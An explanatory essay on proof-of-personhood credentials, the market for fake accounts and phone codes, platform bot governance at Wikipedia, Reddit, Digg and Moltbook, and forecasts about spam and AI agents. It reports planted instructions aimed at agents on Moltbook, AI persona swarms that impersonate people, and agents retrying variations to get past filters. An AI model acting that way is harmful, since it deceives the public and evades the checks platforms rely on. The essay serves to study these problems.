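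An issuer that keeps almost no records also has trouble helping people who lose their phones. If it doesn't know which credential belonged to whom, it can't cancel the right one, and if it issues another anyway, people can falsely claim a loss to get two. Adler and colleagues suggest credentials that expire quickly, so that a loss doesn't matter for long, though holders would then have to renew more often.

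Whoever issues credentials could also decide who speaks. A government could refuse them to dissidents, and in some countries even travelling to an enrolment office could be dangerous. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, two of Adler's co-authors, Nouran Soliman and Tobin South, say there should be many issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. This would loosen the limit on accounts, because a forum that accepts three issuers must expect some people to hold three accounts. That is tolerable for most purposes but not for a vote. World ID is far from having many issuers, since only Tools for Humanity distributes the Orb, according to Forrester.

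*Paying for Iris Scans*, from the American privacy group EPIC, argues that people paid to enrol aren't choosing freely if they need the money. It quotes a worker at a Nairobi bus terminal who had heard about the payments: "The money will help me. Right now life isn't easy." Refusing to pay such people would leave them poorer, but the payments also attract those with the most reason to rent out their credentials later.

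Supporters often respond to concerns about exclusion that credentials can be optional. In November 2025, some tickets for the singer Ricardo Arjona's concerts in Guatemala were reserved for World ID holders, according to Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand*. Fans who didn't want an iris scan could still try for the other tickets, but they had to compete with bots. Adler and colleagues expect that agents without a credential will come to look suspicious, because trustworthy owners will have a reason to get one. The same reasoning applies to people and would make an optional credential hard to refuse.

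A site can keep another way in for people without credentials, such as paying a deposit or waiting for a set period. That route has to be manageable for them, but no easier for an abuser than renting somebody's credential.

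## Fake accounts and how platforms govern them

Few sites require proof of personhood. Most require new users to provide an e-mail address, a CAPTCHA answer and perhaps a code sent to a phone, and merchants sell accounts that have already passed these checks.

### How merchants make an account

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) studied the trade by buying 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants, with Twitter's permission. They bought the accounts between June 2012 and April 2013, usually a thousand at a time, and received 70 per cent of their orders within a day. The table combines the merchants' prices with those in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a talk by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues.

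| Stage | What the merchant needs | Price, about 2012–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | 15,000 to 30,000 network addresses, so that sign-ups seem to come from different people | $250 a month |
| E-mail | An address that can receive a confirmation link | $5–8 per thousand |
| Test | CAPTCHA answers from a solving service | $0.70 per thousand |
| Phone, if the site requires it | A number that can receive a code | $100–150 per thousand in bulk |
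| Ageing | Time | Free |
| Sale | A finished Twitter account, with no phone check | $10–200 per thousand, median $40 |

Merchants let accounts age because Twitter would suspend a new account on weak evidence of abuse but required stronger evidence to suspend an old one. The accounts in the study had been in stock for a median of 31 days, and one merchant's accounts had been in stock for almost a year. Twitter looked mainly for spamming, which an unsold account doesn't do, so it caught only 8 per cent of the accounts that stayed dormant.

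When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, it stopped 92 per cent of the merchants' attempts to register accounts. The merchants kept trying, and avoided the test for about two-thirds of the accounts by signing up from fresh IP addresses, probably on hijacked computers. E-mail confirmation had a clearer effect on price. Accounts with a confirmed e-mail address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without.

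Customers had little protection against fraud. One merchant tried to sell Thomas and colleagues the same thousand accounts three times. *Understanding the Role of Outsourced Labor in Web Service Abuse* (Motoyama, 2011) describes a freelancer who was hired to supply 5,000 e-mail accounts and pasted the same 508 repeatedly to fill the order.

### Suspending millions at once

Thomas and colleagues trained a detector on the accounts they had bought. Each merchant's software generated usernames by a formula, so Wendy Hunt might become WendyHunt5 and Kristina Levy might become KristinaLevy6. Many real people choose such names, so the detector also checked how the account had signed up. Scripts skipped steps that people usually take, such as viewing the tutorial for new users, and one merchant's script completed the form within a second.

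The detector recognised 95 per cent of the accounts the researchers had bought from 27 merchants. When they ran it on a year of Twitter registrations, it found several million more. In a typical active month, the merchants had registered 10 to 20 per cent of all the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam. They earned between $127,000 and $459,000 from their accounts that year, which is very little for a business that supplied so many of a large network's spam accounts.

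Twitter then suspended the accounts. The owners of only 0.08 per cent of them appealed, and Twitter judged 93 per cent of those appeals fraudulent too. That leaves about 60 mistakes per million suspensions, though some wrongly suspended users may have given up without appealing.

Thomas and colleagues immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts from ten merchants, and 90 per cent were already suspended when they arrived. "All of the stock got suspended," one merchant told them. Two weeks later, only 54 per cent of a new batch arrived suspended. List prices had hardly moved. At $40 per thousand, and without replacements for suspended accounts, a working account cost 4 cents before the suspensions, 40 cents just after them and 9 cents two weeks later.

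The market recovered because merchants could still create accounts to replace the ones they had lost. Thomas and colleagues had warned that their detector would lose accuracy once merchants adapted, and they recommended checking accounts at registration. An AI agent would make both detection and registration checks harder. It can open the tutorial, choose a name that follows no formula and post about gardening for a month while the account ages, though it still needs a phone number if the site asks for one.

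### The price of a phone number

Phone checks made accounts 10 to 100 times as expensive, according to a talk by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, but merchants found cheaper numbers. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and found that many merchants used free internet telephone services. Others used short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, and probably hired people to enter the codes. Prices fell by 30 to 40 per cent, until Google penalised the phone companies whose numbers appeared most often in abuse.

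Today's merchants run "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes they receive. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which follows the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025:

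| By country, all platforms | Price | By platform, all countries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta and Shopify | $0.08 |

These prices are for a code rather than a finished account, so they should be compared with the 10 to 15 cents that bulk buyers paid for phone verification in 2012–13. In twelve years the price for most large platforms has barely changed. Quality varies by provider. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one provider's codes worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. At 26 cents a code, with no refunds, each successful verification would cost $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from whether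 the provider uses real SIM cards, because many platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers.

Phone verification codes are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo ID. The higher price does little to protect Japanese Facebook users, because an account registered with a Russian number can post about Japanese politics without most readers noticing. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other people can see the phone number tied to an account, so a local campaign needs local numbers.

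That difference shows up before elections. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 15 per cent for WhatsApp and 12 per cent for Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They think influence campaigns probably caused the rise, though prices alone can't show who was buying. An extra 15 cents per account wouldn't deter a campaign with any budget, so the index may be more useful as a warning that someone is buying fake accounts in bulk.

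Jon Roozenbeek, one of the project's leaders, calls the need for phone numbers a "choke point", but it is a weaker one than the banks that spammers depended on. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling codes for Russian numbers. They still sold codes for other countries' numbers, and some of these vendors were operating from Russia.

### Why billions of removals leave a stable remainder

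Facebook removed 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, 426 million in the first quarter of 2023 and 1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, according to enforcement reports from its owner, Meta. Yet Meta's estimate of the remaining fake accounts has stayed between about 3 and 5 per cent of monthly users.

The two figures measure different things. Removals are a flow, while the remaining accounts are a stock that depends on how long each one survives:

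accounts remaining = new accounts per day × average days before removal

If 3 per cent of about 3 billion users are fake, that is 90 million fake accounts. Removing a billion in three months means removing about 11 million a day. If all of these had been active on the site, fake accounts would last about eight days on average. But Facebook says it catches most of them within minutes of registration, before they count as users. If it catches 99 per cent that quickly, only about 110,000 a day get through, and they would have to last more than two years on average to keep the total at 90 million.

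The removal figure therefore mostly reflects how many crude attempts people make to create fake accounts. If someone runs a script that registers another billion accounts and Facebook deletes them immediately, removals double and users notice nothing. The fake accounts that remain matter much more, and they are harder to count. Meta's reviewers estimate their number by examining a sample of accounts, and will miss fakes that look convincingly human.

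A company as large as Meta can afford excellent detection, but it may not want to remove everything it detects. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The documents also showed that Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud, and charged higher rates to suspected advertisers below that threshold. Meta said the documents gave a selective view and that the 10 per cent figure was a rough overestimate.

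### Wikipedia: approval before editing

Wikipedia allows bots whose operators get permission. It had to decide early how to treat bots, because in October 2002 a program called Rambot began adding some 30,000 articles on American towns, written from census data. The articles were mostly accurate, but one person had used a bot to change the character of the encyclopedia in a few days.

Under the English Wikipedia's current bot policy, a bot's operator describes its task to the Bot Approvals Group, a few experienced volunteers. Other editors can object. If the group is satisfied, it allows a trial, often of about 50 edits, and checks the results before approving the task. The bot works from its own labelled account, and editors can hide its changes from their lists of recent edits. A bot doing routine work should make no more than about one edit every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. The operator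 must answer complaints and repair any damage, and an administrator can block a bot that malfunctions.

Approved bots now do much of the work of defending Wikipedia. One of them, ClueBot NG, reverts vandalism. Its operators set it to wrongly revert no more than 0.1 per cent of good edits, and at that setting it catches about 40 per cent of vandalism. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker (2013) studied four periods when the bot was down and found that bad edits stayed up almost twice as long, though people eventually removed them.

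The policy works only on operators who apply for approval. In 2015 editors uncovered a group that wrote promotional articles and charged the subjects to protect those articles, and blocked 381 accounts. Nobody in the group had asked for approval, so volunteers had to trace it through editing patterns and technical records.

### Reddit: checks for suspicious accounts

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a new policy on bots on 25 March 2026 under the title "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Under the policy, as described in PPC Land (2026), developers can register permitted bots, which then get an "App" label beside their names. Reddit may ask an account that behaves like an unregistered bot to confirm that a person is behind it, and accounts that fail may face restrictions. Huffman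 said such checks would be rare, and Reddit has ruled out checking the identity of all its users.

Reddit's check for human users starts with Face ID or a passkey, a login that the user approves on their own device, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. This is quick and doesn't give Reddit the user's name, but it doesn't limit each person to one account, so a hired worker could approve hundreds in turn. Reddit was considering World ID to impose such a limit, and would use government ID only where the law requires it.

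Reddit also decided not to ban AI-written text across the site, though individual forums can. A person may therefore pass the check and let an AI model write every post. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Huffman's aim from the announcement, which is that "you know when you're talking to a person". Allowing AI-written posts is hard to reconcile with that aim.

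Most of the enforcement is older than the new policy. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, but like Facebook's removals, that figure doesn't show how many remain. Reddit also cancels nearly 2 million fake votes a day. In July it said its systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, reports a 20 per cent fall in users' exposure to spam over a year, whereas Chen (2026), in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, compares it with the previous three months. A later PPC Land report explains that the 23 million in Hutchinson's title are views that Reddit says it prevented.

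Volunteer moderators still made more than 52 per cent of removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). But they can miss competent AI accounts. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum over four months, and the moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them.

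Spammers can also become moderators. Ahmed, a marketer who helps companies get cited by AI assistants, told Bloomberg about helping some customers start and moderate new forums. Ahmed said of removals, "We just need to keep pushing out good new content at regular intervals". This follows from the profit condition. If a post costs almost nothing and an AI model may quote it before it is deleted, moderators have to delete posts very quickly to make posting unprofitable.

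Users worried most about false positives. One told Reddit that she had lost her Instagram account after Instagram's software flagged her as a bot, and that she had not got it back even after sending videos of herself. Others pointed out that people could report an account as a bot because they disliked its owner's opinions.

### Digg: two months in 2026

Digg, which let users vote on links years before Reddit became dominant, reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed two months later. Its founders had hoped to give moderators' repetitive work to AI, according to Gizmodo (2026). Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026) that spammers had noticed within hours that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors' products, but "none of it was enough,"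 and it could no longer tell whether votes and comments were real.

This is the clearest recent case of a service falling out of defensive equilibrium, but bots may not have been the main cause. Mezzell also blamed users' loyalty to their existing communities, and he gave no figures for the share of fake votes. The company had just laid off much of its staff and might have found it easier to blame bots than a lack of interest.

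A site is especially vulnerable to spam when it has few users and a strong reputation with Google. Ten thousand bots would be half the accounts on a site with ten thousand real users, but less than 0.01 per cent of Reddit's daily users. Digg's old reputation with Google made each spam link valuable from the first day of its relaunch, before the site had enough real voters to outvote the bots or enough volunteers to remove them. Digg returned in May as an aggregator of AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

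### Moltbook: 88 agents for each owner

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, while people watched. Within days it had 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone could access its database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit registrations, and Gal Nagli of Wiz had one agent register 500,000 accounts. If the 1.5 million included those accounts, they made up a third of it.

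Moltbook also had no way to check that a poster was an AI. People could submit their own posts through the same channel as the agents, so some of the conversations about agents plotting in secret that alarmed readers may have been human jokes. Ning Li used the timing of posts to separate agents running on a schedule from those that people were prompting, and traced none of the most famous episodes to a clearly autonomous agent.

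Li also found that four accounts had written 32 per cent of all comments, often within seconds of one another. Their share fell to 0.5 per cent after Moltbook went offline to fix the security hole and reset every agent's credentials. Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Simula laboratory in Norway found a lot of cryptocurrency promotion in the posts they examined, and instructions aimed at other agents in 2.6 per cent of them. That rate is thousands of times the rate of planted instructions on the open web, as one would expect on a site where every reader is supposed to be a model.

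These findings come from the first few weeks of Moltbook, which Meta bought in March. The site had hardly any rules, so the findings are a poor guide to how agents behave under supervision. They are better evidence of how the agents' owners behave. When extra accounts were free, a few people made enormous numbers of them, as others had with e-mail addresses and web pages.

### Who can afford to check

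Labels and registration scale well because bot operators do most of the labeling and registering themselves. A small forum could copy Reddit's "App" label or Wikipedia's speed limit in an afternoon. It could also require phone codes, which add only about ten cents to the cost of an account. A spammer earning as much per message as the Storm botnet would need to send nearly 13,000 messages to earn that back.

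Methods for finding operators who don't register are much harder for other platforms to copy. Wikipedia relies on volunteers who have spent years learning what suspicious editing looks like, and Meta relies on being able to observe billions of accounts. Reddit has both, but Digg had neither when it reopened, and buying detection from vendors didn't make up for the lack.

Wikipedia's approval process would also fail if every user had an agent to edit with. At half an hour per application, a million applications would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working full time for a year. Wikipedia could approve the companies that make agents instead, but then its policy would no longer make individual operators repair the damage. A single limit covering all of an owner's agents would keep some of that responsibility, and it would have stopped Nagli's half-million accounts if Moltbook could tell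 they were all his.

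## Past and present forecasts about spam and bots

How much trouble AI agents cause for sites like Wikipedia and Reddit will depend on how many people use agents and what they use them for. People have been making predictions about spam and bots for more than twenty years, and the dates given in several of those predictions have passed.

### Gates in 2004: spam "solved" in two years

In January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CBS News' *Gates*, he described three methods: a CAPTCHA for the sender, proof of work by the sender's computer, and a payment much like an attention bond, which he thought would dominate in the long run.

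When Bill Gates predicted the end of spam, it made up about 60 per cent of e-mail, according to Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*. Nearly three years later, the blog post *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006) reported that spam had got worse. Spammers were using botnets to evade sender checks, and random text and pictures to get past filters. Microsoft later reported that spam had reached 97 per cent of e-mail, according to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*.

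*Bill Gates was right about spam* (2008), by another blogger, described a Gmail account that had caught 19,326 spam messages in 30 days, with none missed and no false positives. One mailbox is weak evidence, but it is compatible with Microsoft's figure, which counted spam sent rather than spam that reached an inbox. A Microsoft spokesman had given Datamation a softer forecast, that spam would become "almost an afterthought", and this came true for many Gmail users a few years late.

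Gates was more wrong about the method than about the result. Two months before Davos, he had written about a Microsoft filter that learned from the reports of nearly 200,000 customers and was said to block up to 95 per cent of spam. Even 95 per cent wasn't yet enough. When 60 per cent of e-mail is spam, a filter that good lets through 3 spam messages for every 40 legitimate ones, so spam makes up 7 per cent of the inbox. When spam reached 89 per cent of e-mail, the same filter would have left an inbox that was 29 per cent spam, and getting back to 7 per cent would have required blocking 99 per cent of spam. But a mail company could improve its filter by itself, whereas payments would have required senders and recipients everywhere to change their software.

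### Warnings that spam would kill e-mail

Other people feared that the same growth threatened e-mail itself. In the CAN-SPAM Act, Congress declared that spam threatened the convenience and efficiency of e-mail. In an October 2003 Pew survey, a quarter of American e-mail users said spam had made them use e-mail less. Gillmor (2004) wrote in *Save the Mails*, "More and more, I find myself avoiding my e-mail client." He had learned of Gates's forecast through RSS, a way of subscribing to updates from websites.

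These warnings had no deadline, but e-mail survived years in which most messages were spam, which counts against them. Filters worked better than predicted, and people accepted more inconvenience. If 90 per cent of e-mail is spam and nothing filters it, someone who gets 20 real messages a day must delete 180 others. At three seconds each, that takes nine minutes, which is irritating but worth it to stay in touch with everyone they know. RSS couldn't replace e-mail, because Gillmor's friends couldn't use it to write to him.

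### Prince in 2026: bots ahead in 2027

Matthew Prince of Cloudflare said at the South by Southwest festival in March 2026 that "we suspect that in 2027" bot traffic will exceed human traffic, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare CEO*. He argued that an agent may visit a thousand times as many sites as a person doing the same task, and that bot traffic, long about 20 per cent of the total, was rising steadily. Cloudflare's count showed bots ahead less than three months later, at least seven months earlier than he had expected.

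Prince explained the error by saying that agent traffic had grown faster than he expected. That may be part of the reason, but agents were under 2 per cent of AI-driven traffic in HUMAN Security's figures for December 2025. His starting point probably mattered more. If bots make up 20 per cent of traffic, their traffic must quadruple relative to human traffic to equal it. If they make up 30 per cent, Cloudflare's figure for all traffic in September 2025, it needs to grow only 2.3-fold. Bots were already ahead at the start of 2025 in HTML requests, the measure Prince used to announce the crossover.

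He was right about the direction but didn't say which measure he meant. Osmonbekov notes that Thales dates the crossover to 2023. FlowingData's offhand suggestion that bots might reach 90 per cent within a year doesn't specify a measure either. To reach that share, bots would have to grow almost sevenfold relative to people starting from June's share of HTML requests, or 21-fold starting from 30 per cent of all traffic.

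### Where "90 per cent synthetic by 2026" came from

Another popular forecast is that AI will generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026. News reports such as The Brussels Times' *Half of new online articles written by AI, research shows* attribute it to Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) says that experts estimate the share could be that high, but its only source for the estimate is a 2020 book by Nina Schick, a consultant who writes about deepfakes.

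Schick described the estimate differently in a podcast interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). She said that some experts she had spoken to expected up to 90 per cent of *audiovisual* content to be synthetic by the end of the decade. She called this "a really punchy stat" and didn't name the experts. In the same answer she praised Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video. Its chief executive, Riparbelli (2025), recalls in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* that five years earlier he predicted 95 per cent of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. Riparbelli, who had a commercial interest in AI video, may have been one of her experts.

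In November 2022 Schick told a public-relations conference that she thought 2026 was more accurate than 2030. Communicate magazine's *CIPR CONF 2022* (2022) said Europol's report supported her, but Europol had relied on her book. The claim therefore seems to rest on conversations with unnamed people rather than a study.

It was also far too high, at least for text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and 2026, and a second on the English ones. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors mistook human writing for AI. In August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6 per cent on the most prominent sites, judged by the links to them, and 27.5 per cent on the least prominent.

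The overall share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate it would reach 90 per cent in late 2034, but it may never get there. Graphite found that AI's share of new English-language articles had levelled off at about half. If the same is true of other pages, the share for the whole web will also stop rising at about half. Schick's 2021 forecast was about audio and video and runs to the end of the decade, so these figures don't test it.

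### Four forecasts about agents

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues build on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them shape how an economy is organised. Agents could greatly reduce these costs. For example, an agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday home in summer 2027, and bargain with many owners at once. But reducing the effort involved also causes congestion, as when employers receive more tailored job applications than they can read. Shahidi and colleagues expect most internet activity to eventually come from agents, and platforms to respond with identity checks, limits, and charges for posting or crawling.

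Congestion has already begun, as curl's maintainers found. It is less clear that charges will follow, since curl rejected a deposit and the National Institutes of Health chose a cap. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to resist advertising and other nudges better than people do. Allouah and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this, because an "Overall Pick" label more than doubled one model's purchases of a product. Shahidi and colleagues' chapter has five authors, one of whom works for Amazon, which has a stake in how shops treat outside agents.

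In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to form a vast economy by accident, with few barriers between it and the human one. They treat this more as an assumption than a conclusion, but argue that no single company or government could put up the barriers alone. They worry about a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They also expect agents to haggle with one another at great speed, and people with better agents to get better deals.

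The AI agent economy is still small. Osmonbekov reports that the research firm PitchBook estimates agents handle around $200 billion of work, about 1 per cent of the $20 trillion they plausibly could. A startup estimates that agents produce only $36 billion of economic value a year.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) predict that agents will need shared systems outside the models themselves, much as online shopping needed encrypted connections. These systems would link an agent to a person or company accountable for it, certify its properties, give its traffic a separate channel and undo its mistakes. They point out that an agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a way to undo mistakes helps even if only one company adopts it. If agents follow the same path as e-mail, systems for undoing mistakes will spread before IDs do.

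Agents may also be traceable without IDs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive phrases, called canaries, where a troublesome agent will read them. The company that runs the agent can then search its records for these phrases and find the owner. This wouldn't require every agent to register in advance, but it would need the company's cooperation.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) is the gloomiest of the four. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, coordinate while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas to make an opinion look popular, harass a journalist or fill the web with text for future models to learn from.

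Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possible rather than inevitable. They acknowledge that in Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But they think AI could remove the limits of campaigns that people run by hand. That is plausible, though more convincing accounts won't necessarily reach or persuade undecided voters. The forecast is also hard to test, because an undetected swarm leaves the same public evidence as no swarm.

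Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus normally ask for a measurable outcome and a date. None of the four forecasts has both, so the table includes some suggested tests for the end of 2028.

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shahidi and colleagues: congestion leads to charges and identity checks | Several of the largest job or social sites charge per application or post, or limit each verified person to one account | Those sites cope with filters and free caps |
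| Tomašev and colleagues: a vast agent economy that can harm the human one | Agents on both sides settle a tenth of online purchases, and a fault among them costs other people money | Agents mostly fill in forms at ordinary shops |
| Chan and colleagues: shared infrastructure becomes indispensable | Most large shops give identified agents better access | Agents trade widely while passing as ordinary browsers |
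| Schroeder and colleagues: swarms distort democratic debate | Investigators document a swarm and measure its effect on opinion or turnout | The swarms they find have no measurable effect |

### Whether spam is a good guide to agents

Forecasters often start from a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that resemble the new one. The argument for using spam as one is that the incentives behind it don't depend on the technology. When anyone could reach strangers for almost nothing, a few people produced enormous quantities of e-mail, blog comments, fake accounts and robocalls. Agents also make each extra attempt cheap, most websites are still open to anyone, and people flooded Moltbook with agents within days. Spam offers thirty years of evidence from many services, while Muse and Dots are only a few months old.

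This record can make the defences look better than they were, because the services that survived are the easiest to remember. A fair reference class has to include failures as well as successes such as e-mail and web search. Usenet lost most of its role as a place for public discussion, though spam was only one of the reasons, and Digg's relaunch lasted two months.

The best argument against comparing agents to spam and bots is that agents often work for people a site wants to serve. Rudy Yang, the PitchBook analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, compares agents to a new category of customer. A high block rate was a good sign for a spam filter, as long as legitimate mail got through, but a shop that blocks most agents could be turning away customers.

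Agents can also adapt during an attempt, which a spam message can't do once sent. Even without learning, an agent that tries 50 variations has a 39 per cent chance of getting past a filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts, and if it learns from each refusal, it will do better. Motoyama and colleagues warned in 2010 that this kind of advance could give software the advantage over CAPTCHAs. Limiting attempts still helps, as it does with CAPTCHAs. With only five tries, the agent's chance falls to about 5 per cent.

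Defenders can use agents too. Spam was a nuisance partly because it took far more effort to read than to send, and an agent that reads the mail first narrows that gap. For example, if a bug report to curl came without a test program, an agent could try to write one. Schroeder and colleagues argue that well-meaning swarms can't simply cancel out malicious ones, because outrage spreads more easily than civil argument and honest campaigners won't impersonate people. That objection is good when agents compete to persuade the public, but it matters much less for a bug report that a program can test.

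It isn't clear whether adaptable attackers or automated defenders will gain more. Either way, spam is a better guide to what abusers will do than to how a shop should treat its customers' agents. The early history of online retail may be a closer comparison for shopping. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making prices so easy to compare. Large differences persisted, perhaps because people's time remained valuable. Agents can spend more time comparing prices than people would, but sellers can respond by making their prices harder to compare.
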